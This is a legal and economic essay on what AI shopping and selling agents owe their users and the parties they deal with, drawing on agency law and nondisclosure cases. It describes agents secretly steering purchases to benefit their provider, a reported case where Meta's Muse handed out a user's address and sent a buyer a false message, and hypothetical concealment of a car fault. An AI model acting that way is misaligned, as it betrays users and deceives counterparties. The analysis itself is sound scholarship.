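# Duties of disclosure and loyalty for AI agents acting on behalf of people

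## The parties, the information gaps and two test cases

An AI agent is software that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks for a person, such as buying, booking or negotiating, with little step-by-step approval. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model but returns text and waits for the next prompt, whereas an agent takes a step, reads the result and takes the next step until it finishes the task or needs permission. The agent may open websites, search an inbox, draw on earlier conversations and pay with the person's card.

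The law has had centuries to work out what a human go-between must say, to whom, and whose interests come first, but it has no settled answer yet for software. The difficulty comes mostly from unequal information. An agent that has compared forty offers and searched ten years of email often has more information than both the person who sent it and the party it is dealing with. The law has three standards for a better-informed party: arm's-length dealing, good faith and fiduciary duty. They differ in how much information that party must volunteer and how far it may pursue its own interests.

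### What current agents do

Two prominent consumer agents appeared in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and advertises "selling a car for more" as one result. Users choose which accounts to connect and whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026).

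OpenAI's Dots followed at the end of the month. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. In November OpenAI added a payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots buy things with the user's card. OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, according to Owen (2026) in *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*.

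Amazon, which is also a retailer, launched its "Buy for Me" agent earlier, in April 2025. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes how the agent uses other retailers' websites to buy products that Amazon does not stock, without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon merged it into "Alexa for Shopping", which uses the shopper's whole shopping history to recommend and buy products.

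### The four roles

Every transaction through an AI agent involves four roles. The *user* is the person the agent acts for, known in agency law (the rules on acting through others) as the principal. The *AI agent* is the software. The *provider* is the company behind the software, or two companies if a developer trains the model and a separate deployer runs the agent for users. Meta is both developer and deployer of Muse, while a start-up that builds an AI travel agent on a model rented from OpenAI is only a deployer. The *counterparty* is the person or firm the agent deals with on the user's behalf, or that party's own agent.

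Agency law traditionally deals with three of these parties: a principal, an agent and a third party. AI agents add a fourth, the provider. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) see this addition as the source of the problem, because the deployer can influence the agent to benefit itself at the user's expense. A human broker may also have an employer with its own interests, but the broker can refuse to go along and faces personal consequences for disloyalty.

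A deployer can influence an agent simply through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that is normally added to whatever the user types and that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its model specification, ranked instructions from the platform and from developers above those from users. One sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to favour certain sellers could therefore override a user's wish for the best price. In the same specification, OpenAI approved of an assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to talk about its own company's range. This behaviour would be a serious fault in an agent that a person has sent out to compare shops, though it is unobjectionable in a shop's own assistant, which everyone understands to be working for the shop.

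A developer can also influence the agent through training, and not always for money. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical ones, and the agent picks the more expensive one because its seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent learned in training. Nobody takes a commission, but the user unknowingly pays extra to support someone else's principles.

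*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls all these parties that influence the agent, including advertisers, "shadow principals". An agent that appears to serve its user while quietly favouring a shadow principal is a "double agent".

### Two information gaps

Here, an agent "knows" information if the software has processed it and can use it in the task. This definition does not depend on any theory of machine minds.

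One information gap is between the user on one side and the agent and its provider on the other. The user sees the purchase but usually not the offers the agent passed over, how it ranked them, or whether a seller pays the provider for sales. An approval prompt lets the user veto a $450 purchase, but does not show them the $425 offer further down the list. An audit trail, which Muse has, shows what the agent did but may not explain why it ranked one seller above another.

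The information can also be held in different places. The agent's logs contain the rejected offers, while the commission is in a contract in the provider's files. Meta plans a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key to the conversations and data, so Meta cannot read them. That is good for privacy, but it may mean that no person would know about both the rejected offers and the commission.

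The agent learns a great deal about the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agents that check prices against a user's learned preferences and willingness to pay. Willingness to pay is the user's reservation price, the worst price the user would still accept. The agent needs to know this price to decide when to walk away, but if it is disloyal, it could also use the price to work out how much the user will put up with.

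There is little evidence so far on how often providers exploit this gap. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations put the user, Amazon's profit margin or its advertisers first. This shows an incentive to steer users and a lack of disclosure, but not that Amazon steers anyone. Stocker and Lehr's argument is also theoretical. They worry that users have an illusion of exclusive control and take no steps against influences they do not suspect.

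The other gap lies between the user's side and the counterparty. An agent with access to the user's email and documents may know that the goods have a fault, that the user is desperate to sell by Friday, or that a rival offer has just fallen through. The counterparty may not even know it is dealing with software. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that agents currently use credentials their users share with them, so the agent looks like the user to the other side.

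Riedl and Desai treat the last point as a separate problem, which they call the disclosure problem. A seller wants to know who stands behind a deal to judge whether that person can pay. Riedl and Desai think existing systems mostly take care of this in ordinary online shopping, since a card check identifies someone who will pay. The problem remains in dealings that come before any payment or involve none. Their example is a bot that books restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody buys the reservation, the restaurant has an empty table and no one to charge for it.

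A real case from September 2026 shows both gaps. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that within a day Muse had agreed a deal and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb did not know about the visit, and the buyer did not know that the message was untrue. This is a single episode, and early on it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had, according to Sood (2026) in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. The distinction makes little difference to the buyer, who received a false statement either way.

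False statements are the easier part of the subject, because all three standards forbid lying. The standards come apart over silence.

### Why the duty must fall on a person or a company

The word "agent" can mislead here because it had a legal meaning before it was applied to software. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Riedl and Desai take this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, and stress that it requires both sides to consent, which software does not do.

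An AI agent also can't be made to pay for losses it causes. Suppose a principal authorises a human agent to spend up to $100 on a courier, and the agent spends $150. If the overspend falls outside the agent's authority, the agent owes the $50 difference. Much of agency law works because human agents know they can face financial and even criminal penalties for misconduct. The threat of these penalties doesn't deter a program. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it; software has no legal personality and no assets from which a court could satisfy a judgment.

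Any duty must therefore fall on the user, the deployer or the developer, and phrases such as "the agent's duty of loyalty" only make sense as shorthand for a duty on one of them. The instrument rule would place the duty on the user. That fits dealings with the counterparty fairly well, since a person who sends a tool to negotiate should expect to be responsible for its statements. It fits the user's relationship with the provider badly, because an AI agent, unlike an ordinary tool, still follows its maker's instructions after the sale.

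Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that existing agency law would close this gap, because it requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want legislation to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers. Riedl and Desai emphasize industry practice more. They want developers to train models to be loyal to the user and to make disclosures to third parties, and they warn that courts may otherwise hold companies liable.

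### The three standards

In arm's-length dealing, each side looks after its own interests, as in the old maxim *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware". A party may not lie about a material fact, meaning one likely to affect a reasonable person's decision, but may stay silent about it. This right to stay silent has exceptions, some of them large.

Good faith is a standard of honesty and fair dealing between parties who may each pursue their own interest. A seller acting in good faith can hold out for a high price and keep its reservation price secret, but it cannot win by conduct that the other side could fairly call dishonest or underhand. The boundary of acceptable conduct is vaguer than in arm's-length dealing, and how much a party must volunteer depends heavily on the setting.

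A fiduciary must put another person's interests before its own, within the scope of a relationship of trust. Trustees, lawyers and human agents are all fiduciaries. Their central obligation is the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the beneficiary's benefit and take no profit from the role without informed consent. In Riedl and Desai's illustration, a principal authorises an agent to spend $10,000 on a hundred widgets. The agent finds a seller who asks $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has broken the duty, even though the principal got what he asked for at the price he named, because the saving belonged to the principal.

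Each standard governs a relationship, so more than one can apply to the same transaction. A person selling a house expects loyalty from the estate agent, but the buyer expects much less. An AI agent's dealings involve at least two such relationships, between user and provider and between user and counterparty, and the same standard need not apply to both.

### Case A: the $450 purchase

The first test case adapts an example from Riedl and Desai. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds the identical item at $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It buys the $450 one because its provider has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai do not specify the terms of the deal. In this version, the provider is also the deployer and earns a $20 commission. The user does not know about the commission or the cheaper offer.

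The user has paid $25 more than necessary. The provider takes $20 of that as commission, and the seller keeps $430, $5 more than its rival was asking. The loss is small, but a provider that did this a million times would collect $20 million.

Riedl and Desai also discuss a human agent who has up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten in the morning, and who chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable. That agent has probably done nothing wrong, because the extra spending was for the principal's sake. The agent in Case A had no such reason to spend more, because the items were identical. It kept within its budget, delivered the right item and told no lies, so by the usual measures it was helpful and did no visible harm, but a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty.

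The commission is an assumption, since OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that users' conversations stay out of its ad systems, but this does not quite rule out commissions. Constantin adds that until the encrypted version arrives, the promise about conversations is a policy, which Meta could change, rather than a technical guarantee.

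### Case B: the gearbox

The second case is invented. A user asks an agent to sell a car. The agent has read a message in the user's email from a garage reporting a fault in the gearbox. The car is worth $9,000 if sound and $6,500 with the fault. A potential buyer does not ask about the gearbox. The agent does not mention the fault and makes no false statements.

A buyer who pays the price of a sound car overpays by $2,500. The user receives the whole gain, and the provider earns nothing extra from the agent's silence. Loyalty to the user would have solved the problem in Case A, but here it gives the agent a reason to keep quiet.

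The set-up is plausible, since Meta already offers Muse for both reading email and selling cars. The user may or may not have opened the garage's message. Owners who sell their cars themselves may forget such emails or never read them, and can then honestly say they know of no fault. But once an agent has searched the inbox, it can use the information about the fault in the sale, whatever the owner remembers.

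## When silence is lawful and when it counts as deceit

By default, English and American courts let people making a bargain keep what they know to themselves. *Culpable Silence* (1998), an article on non-disclosure in contracts, quotes the legal scholar Muriel Fabre-Magnan, who found English law "traditionally hostile to the imposition of duties of disclosure". The usual authorities are two nineteenth-century cases about ordinary goods, though neither ruling was quite as broad as its reputation suggests.

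### Tobacco and oats

In February 1815 Hector Organ, a merchant in New Orleans, was bargaining with the firm of Peter Laidlaw & Co. over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Most people in the city thought Britain and the United States were still at war, which kept the price down. Then three men, one of whose brother had a one-third share in the profits of the purchase, came back from the British fleet with news of a peace treaty. The brother told Organ early on a Sunday morning, and Organ called on Francis Girault, a partner in the firm, soon after sunrise.

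According to the trial record in the US Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Girault asked whether there was any news that would raise the price of tobacco. The record contains no reply from Organ. The two men closed the sale at $7,544.69. A handbill made the news public at about eight that morning, and tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent. Organ's head start was therefore worth about $2,300 to $3,800.

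Laidlaw's firm took the tobacco back, Organ sued for it, and the trial judge told the jury to find for him. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed with the judge about silence. A buyer need not disclose outside events that affect the price, even if he alone knows of them, so long as both sides have equal access to the sources. But neither side may say anything "tending to impose upon" (deceive) the other. The Court ordered a new trial because a jury should have decided whether Organ had misled Girault. Girault's question probably explains that decision, since silence in reply to a direct question can suggest an answer.

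In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), the buyer could inspect the goods. A farmer showed a racehorse trainer a sample of oats, and the trainer ordered 40 to 50 quarters at 34 shillings a quarter, according to LawTeacher's *Smith v Hughes* (2018). The trainer wanted old oats for his horses. After the farmer delivered 16 quarters, the trainer found that they were new and refused them.

The jury sided with the trainer, but the Court of Queen's Bench ordered a new trial because the judge's question to the jury had not distinguished between two mistakes. If the trainer only believed that the oats were old, the sale stood, even if the farmer noticed the mistake and kept quiet. In that case, according to the judgment, the buyer "has himself to blame", and the law does not hold sellers to the standards of "a man of scrupulous morality". But if the trainer believed that the farmer was *promising*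 old oats, and the farmer knew it, the two had not agreed to the same bargain.

Girault could have found out what he didn't know by waiting an hour or two, and the trainer by inspecting the oats more closely. It is harder to blame people for their ignorance when they have no access to the information, and several of the exceptions reflect this.

### The exceptions

American judges often take the exceptions from two summaries by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* matters mainly for cancelling a contract, and section 551 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* for claiming damages. Each gives a similar short list of situations in which someone who withholds a fact is in the same legal position as someone who said it does not exist. Courts may reject either list, and some have rejected parts.

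A seller who says nothing about a subject is safer than one who tells only part of the truth. Anyone who speaks must also disclose what he knows if leaving it out would make his words misleading. Past Paper Hero's *Kannavos v. Annino* recounts a Massachusetts case in which sellers marketed some properties as income-producing apartments without mentioning that the properties violated zoning and permit rules. In 1969, the court let the buyers cancel the purchases, even though they could have checked the public records.

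The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for investors in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping body adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining. Its shares fell about 41 percent, and an investor sued.

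Securities regulations require companies to report known trends of this kind, so Macquarie may well have had a duty to speak. The Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the anti-fraud rule the investor relied on. That rule forbids leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading, so the investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a *pure omission* to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

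*Macquarie* interprets one securities anti-fraud rule and doesn't bind a court in a dispute over a used car. The Court also left open what counts as a statement and when a statement is misleading enough to be a half-truth. Its definition of a pure omission is still useful for AI agents, because it covers silence only when the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning. If an online sales form has a box for "known faults" and the agent leaves it blank, a buyer may reasonably read the blank as "none". Lawmakers can also go further than the anti-fraud rule, as Congress did when it made companies liable for pure omissions in the registration statements they file when offering securities.

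Hiding a fact is worse than not mentioning it. Under section 160 of the contracts *Restatement*, if a person does something intending to keep someone else from learning a fact, or knowing that it is likely to, the act counts as a statement that the fact doesn't exist. Clark's *Handbook of the Law of Contracts* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that "mere silence is quite different from concealment." A car seller who wipes the fault codes from the car's computer before a test drive has concealed the fault without saying anything. An AI agent could do much the same by sending a buyer the service history with one page missing.

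True statements can also become false. Suppose a seller says on Monday that a car has never broken down, and it breaks down on Wednesday. Under section 551(2)(c), he has to take reasonable care to correct himself before the sale on Friday. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981), the Oregon Supreme Court traced this rule to an 1880 speech by Lord Blackburn, who said that someone who discovers that his honest statement was untrue "can no longer honestly keep up that silence". An agent that answers buyers' questions over several days while reading its user's email could easily learn that an earlier answer is no longer true.

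The exception for a known mistake is harder to apply. Under section 161(b), a person who knows that the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract must correct the mistake if keeping quiet would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Section 551(2)(e) covers facts basic to the transaction, and it also requires that the mistaken party have reason to expect disclosure because of the parties' relationship, the customs of the trade or other objective circumstances.

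A fact can affect the price without being basic. In the Institute's examples, a heavy termite infestation in a house is a basic fact, but a buyer's mistaken belief that a planned highway will raise the land's value does not concern one. In America, this exception might have applied to the farmer in *Smith v Hughes*. English law has no general equivalent, although many civil-law countries and consumer statutes impose wider duties to inform.

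Courts have also disagreed about termites and other latent defects, faults that a careful buyer would not find. In *Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank* (1942), a bank sold a house in Massachusetts that it knew had termites, which the buyer could not readily have seen. The court said the law "cannot provide special rules for termites" and refused him a remedy for "bare nondisclosure".

California has the opposite rule for real estate. Sellers must disclose facts that materially affect a property's value or desirability if they know a diligent buyer could not discover them, as the state's Court of Appeal repeated in *Vartanian v. Jedynak* (2011). The buyer must also show that the seller intended to induce him to act, that the silence did induce him, and that he suffered a loss. These requirements come from *Lingsch v. Savage* (1963), which the same court quoted in *Continental Airlines v.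 McDonnell Douglas* (1989).

People in a relationship of trust largely lose the right to stay silent. Fiduciaries must volunteer material facts to the people they serve. A buyer of land may often keep quiet about facts that would raise its value, but "the law is otherwise between partners", according to the *Treatise on the Law of Contracts*. Strangers buying and selling a car are not in a relationship of trust.

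### Whether the user knows what the agent has read

Nearly all these exceptions concern a fact that the silent party knows. In *Fought*, the Oregon court concluded that intention is irrelevant under section 551, because a person is liable for failing to take reasonable care to disclose. But he still has to know the fact. Whether a user is liable for his agent's silence may therefore depend on whether the agent's information counts as the user's knowledge.

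Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the law charges a principal with notice of what a human agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. This rule, called imputation, has exceptions for an agent who is acting against the principal's interests and for one who owes somebody else a duty to keep the fact secret. If a car owner hires a broker to sell the car and the broker reads a letter from the garage about a gearbox fault, the owner has notice of the fault even if the broker never mentions it. Without imputation, an owner could deliberately stay ignorant of faults and leave the sale to a broker who knew about them.

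Imputation fits software badly because it begins with a person who knows something, whereas the law treats software as its user's instrument. If a court took that literally, it would ask only what the user knew. Information held by the agent would not automatically count as the user's knowledge, just as people don't know everything in their filing cabinets.

Unlike a filing cabinet, an AI agent searches the records, writes the advertisement and answers the buyer. Its user gets the work of a human agent without the knowledge that would normally come with it. That is a good reason to extend imputation by analogy, though section 5.03 does not require a court to do so. The extension would need limits, because if "reason to know" covered everything the software could search, a user who connected an inbox holding ten years of email would have notice of all of it.

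Where a fact is stored should matter. A model's *context* is the text available to it when it produces its next output. If the garage's message is in the context when the agent writes the advertisement, the agent is much like a broker who has just read the letter. If the message is in a mailbox that the agent could have searched but did not, the agent at most had reason to know. An agent may also have processed the message in March but have no trace of it in June, because the message was never saved to its memory.

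A model may have learned from public sources in its training data that gearboxes of this make often fail after eight years. The buyer could look that up too, or ask an agent to do it, so the information is more like Organ's peace news than a private letter from a garage.

Courts have little precedent to go on. In *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), a failure in a cryptocurrency platform's systems led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The platform argued that the trader who benefited had known of the mistake. The majority considered what the trading program's programmer had known and found no such knowledge. This approach made sense because the program followed fixed rules. It would rarely help a car buyer when the seller's AI agent stays silent about a faulty gearbox, because the people who trained the language model would not have known about that car.

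### Whether deceit needs a person who intended it

A claim for deceit usually requires a dishonest state of mind. For the Oregon court in *Fought*, it was enough that the defendant set out to mislead, knew that he was misleading, or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Good motives are no defence. But with an AI agent, there may be nobody in any of these states of mind. The user hasn't read the message, and the provider's staff don't know that the car exists.

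English courts have refused to find fraud by combining what one honest person knew with what another said. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its structural trouble, and an estate agent who didn't know about it assured a buyer that the place was good security for a loan. Neither was dishonest, and the Court of Appeal held neither liable in deceit.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts get round the problem by presuming, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as they already do with people who injure others. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program would instead have to take reasonable care. Where the law already holds humans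 to a higher standard, as it does with fiduciaries, that standard would also apply when they use AI.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for asking what a human defendant really thought is to protect liberty, because people who fear liability for innocent mistakes may censor themselves. Current software has no liberty to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it censor itself. Ayres and Balkin also want to prevent anyone from getting a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent, so a principal could not escape a contract by claiming not to know what the software was doing. Contract statutes already work this way. In Connecticut, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of it.

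The proposal is less useful for cases of silence than for false statements. Ayres and Balkin apply it to defamation and copyright, where the program has produced something. Attributing an intention to a silent agent doesn't create a duty to speak. The farmer in *Smith v Hughes* may have intended the trainer to go on thinking that the oats were old, but under that judgment his intention would have made no difference.

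The main objection is that a duty of reasonable care is weaker than a duty of honesty. Suppose a provider tests its selling agent thoroughly, and the agent still misleads a buyer in one sale out of 50,000. The provider has probably taken reasonable care, so that buyer gets nothing. A human seller who knowingly told the same half-truth would have to pay, even if the other 49,999 sales were honest. The provider would therefore owe a lighter duty than the human seller, which is what Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. Presuming that the agent intended to mislead would help the buyer, but it could also mean treating a user as having committed fraud for failing to check an advertisement.

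Shruti Rajagopalan raises a more practical problem in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and prosecute, but an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. This matters less for shopping and selling agents such as Muse, which have an account holder and a well-known company behind them.

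Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the requirement of intention and infer it from the AI agent's conduct. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed new strategies, and they set out factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat such conduct as intentional. The software would not become a legal person. Under this approach, the agent's logs could be the decisive evidence in a case about silence. Logs showing that the agent processed the garage's message and then worded the advertisement to avoid the subject would be much stronger evidence of intent to deceive than logs showing that it never connected the two.

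### The English statement of 2026

Young (2026) observes in *When chatbots mislead* that the traditional English principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement doesn't bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says they are likely to consider it. The statement is mainly about unintended harm, but it also covers false statements by chatbots.

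English law has no authority on whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The taskforce thinks that people may be liable if they present a chatbot as communicating for them, or if they represent that its statements are correct. A business would probably be responsible for what the chatbot on its website tells customers. Someone who only passes on AI output, labelled as such, probably would not be responsible for it, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains. A user whose agent writes to buyers from the user's own account, as Matt Robb's did in the keyboard sale, looks more like the business.

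The taskforce's approach to deceit is quite different from Ayres and Balkin's. A developer or user would be liable only if they intended the AI to produce the false output, or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. No one can be vicariously liable for an AI, as an employer is for an employee, because an AI is not a legal person. Claims for negligent misrepresentation would focus on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment. These rules all concern false statements, so an English buyer complaining about an agent's silence would first have to show that the silence amounted to a statement, most obviously because the agent had told a half-truth.

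### The gearbox

In Case B, an agent is selling a car worth $9,000 if sound and $6,500 with its faulty gearbox. The garage's report of the fault is in the user's email, and the buyer hasn't asked about it. Suppose first that the user has read the report, so there is no dispute about what he knows. In England, a buyer who had a fair chance to inspect the car would probably have no claim based on silence alone. In the United States, the claim would depend on which exception the buyer could use.

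The half-truth exception is the buyer's best chance of proving deceit. An advertisement that gives only the make, year and mileage is safe. "Serviced in May" is literally true, but misleading if the garage found the fault during that service. An agent trying to get a good price has good reason to mention the service, so real sales will often involve more than pure silence.

The bare facts of Case B involve no active concealment. The agent would be engaging in active concealment if it removed the report from the service history, cropped a warning light out of a photograph or made up a reason why the buyer couldn't have the car inspected. If the agent had described the gearbox as sound before the garage's message arrived, it would have a duty to correct that statement.

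The exception for a known mistake might or might not apply. An offer of $9,000 is strong evidence that the buyer thinks the car is sound, and both the user and the agent can see it. The fault reduces the car's value by more than a quarter, which makes it look more like the termites than the highway. But many people who buy used cars from private sellers expect trouble and bring a mechanic, so a court could decide that this buyer had no reason to expect disclosure.

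The outcome under the rule on latent defects depends on the fault and on which state's law applies. A gearbox that slips on every test drive isn't a latent defect, but one that fails only after an hour on the motorway might be. Even if the defect is latent, a Massachusetts court that followed *Swinton* would reject the buyer's claim, and a court that preferred the Californian approach would have to extend a real estate rule to cars to allow it. The exception for relationships of trust doesn't apply unless the buyer is someone like the user's business partner.

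Now suppose the user never opened the garage's message. Neither the exception for a known mistake nor the one for a latent defect applies unless a court imputes the agent's information to him, and no settled rule requires that. The contracts *Restatement* lets a buyer cancel over a material misrepresentation even if it was innocent, so the buyer could still cancel the sale if "Serviced in May" was misleading. The user would not normally be liable for deceit, although he could hardly claim to be innocent if he had told the agent to keep bad news from him.

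The buyer would find it even harder to recover from the provider. Section 551 applies to "one party to a business transaction", and this wording defeated part of the bank's claim in *Fought*. Accountants had given the bank lists of a client's cheques to approve while knowing that the client's president was diverting money, and the bank lost more than $100,000. The Oregon court held that section 551 did not cover the accountants because they were not parties to a transaction with the bank. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether they had the intent needed for ordinary deceit.

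A provider that instructed its agents never to mention defects might well have that intent, but one that only trained them to get good prices probably would not. The buyer could also compare the provider to an estate agent, since under *Lingsch* a seller's estate agent has the same duty as the seller to disclose a known defect. But the court relied partly on the fact that estate agents usually profit from the sale, and in Case B the provider gains nothing extra from the silence.

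## The case for arm's-length dealing

Under arm's-length dealing, users, providers and counterparties make their own contracts, and the law intervenes only when someone lies or when an exception requires them to disclose what they know. One reason to govern AI agents this way is caution, since the products are new and contracts are easier to change than statutes. There is also an economic argument that people would gather less information if they had to give it all away.

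### The reward for searching

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman made the best-known version of this argument in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978). He based much of it on a dispute that Borden (2008) recounts in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*. The mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur spent heavily on aerial surveys in Ontario and concluded that farmland belonging to an estate probably had valuable minerals under it. The company paid the estate $500 for an option to buy the mining rights for $18,000. The copper, silver and zinc turned out to be worth about $1 billion. The estate, which had kept a right to 10 percent of the profits, sued over the company's silence.

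Kronman thought the law should let a company that has surveyed land for minerals buy it from an estate without disclosing what it found. If the company had to tell the estate about the minerals, the estate would refuse to sell at a farmland price, and the company would get little in return for paying for the surveys. The next company wouldn't bother with surveys, and the minerals would stay in the ground. Kronman therefore saw the right to stay silent as a kind of property right in information.

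Suppose a search costs a buyer $100 and has a 20 percent chance of finding $1,000 of hidden value in an item for sale. The search finds $200 of value on average, so a buyer who is allowed to keep quiet expects to gain $100 after costs. If the buyer has to disclose the find, and the owner raises the price by the full $1,000, the buyer loses $100 whether or not the search succeeds, and so has no reason to search. Even if the two sides agreed to split the $1,000 equally, the buyer would only break even on average.

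This argument doesn't justify all nondisclosure. Kronman would still require people to disclose information they acquired casually, since they would have come across it anyway. *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure* (Wonnell, 1991) quotes Richard Posner applying the idea to houses. Sellers who know about termites usually found out by living there, whereas a buyer who knows about oil under the land has probably paid to look for it.

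Courts don't follow this theory, or any other, very consistently. Borden cites Kimberly Krawiec and Kathryn Zeiler, who studied 466 non-disclosure cases and found that no existing theory adequately explained the decisions. Kronman's argument is a reason to adopt a rule, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular judge will decide.

### Buyers, sellers and useful information

The argument also depends on the information being useful to society as well as to the person who has it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the word *foreknowledge* for information that everyone will soon have anyway. Hector Organ's news of the peace treaty was foreknowledge, since it became public an hour or two after he bought the tobacco. Kronman thought such a sale could still move the price and so help farmers decide what to plant. Borden sides with a critic, Robert Birmingham, who replied that the time between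 a winter sunrise and eight o'clock was too short for that, so Organ's purchase only moved money from one merchant to another.

Foreknowledge changes the result of the numerical example. Suppose the $1,000 is a price rise that will happen next week whatever anyone does. On average, the buyer still gains $100, but the owner loses $200, and the $100 spent on the search is wasted.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), the economist Steven Shavell built a model that separates foreknowledge from information that can raise a thing's value, and buyers from sellers. If disclosure is voluntary, people have too much incentive to acquire information. Requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, but buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, or they won't look for useful information.

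The difference arises because the seller already owns the thing. A seller who finds out something good can tell buyers and charge more, so a duty to disclose matters only when the news is bad. A buyer who tells the owner something good just pays a higher price. Wonnell explains the difference by whether the property ends up with someone who knows the relevant fact about it. Someone who recognises a masterpiece at a garage sale and buys it will probably take better care of it, because they know what it is. A seller who hides termites passes the house to someone who doesn't know it needs treatment, so the damage continues.

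Shavell's result for sellers is limited because it assumes that both sides start with the same information, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. Their example is a homeowner who already suspects water under the foundations. If the law makes her show a surveyor's report to the buyer, she may decide not to hire a surveyor and sell the house as if it were an average one. Under certain conditions, letting sellers keep bad results to themselves is more efficient, because more of them will investigate. A duty to disclose whatever an AI agent has read could similarly lead some car owners to refuse to connect their inboxes, although they would also lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

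### When searching costs almost nothing

If an AI agent cuts the cost of the search in the example from $100 to $1, the buyer needs to keep only 0.5 percent of the hidden value to break even, rather than half. A small finder's fee would be enough. Letting the buyer stay silent and keep all of the hidden value looks far too generous as a reward for $1 of effort.

Some reward is still necessary, though, because information is little use until somebody acts on it. Wonnell imagines an art history professor who notices an original painting at a garage sale where the seller thinks it is a print. She made no deliberate search, and she trained in order to teach, so in Kronman's terms she acquired the information casually and ought to disclose it. But she has no reason to do the seller a favour, so if she couldn't profit from buying the painting, she would probably walk away and leave it with someone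 who doesn't know what it is. An AI agent that recognises a painting in an online listing is in much the same position, since its developer didn't train the model to hunt for bargains.

Unlike the people at Wonnell's garage sale, both sides may now have an agent. Anyone who can photograph a painting for a listing can ask an agent to identify it first. As more sellers do this, the buyer's discovery becomes more like Organ's news, which the other side would soon have had anyway, and the case for rewarding the discovery weakens.

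AI agents could also make it harder to stay silent. Borden describes Saul Levmore's argument that a careful seller would ask every buyer, "Do you know anything that would make me raise my price?" A buyer who refuses to answer reveals that they know something, and one who falsely says no commits fraud. Levmore concluded that protecting searchers would require letting them lie. Bar-Gill and Porat see the same problem with a seller's right to silence. Few people selling an old painting think to ask such a question, but an AI agent could ask it in every negotiation. Since arm's-length dealing forbids lying, buyers' agents could protect their silence only by refusing to answer every such question, even when they had nothing to hide. Software could probably follow that policy more consistently than people do.

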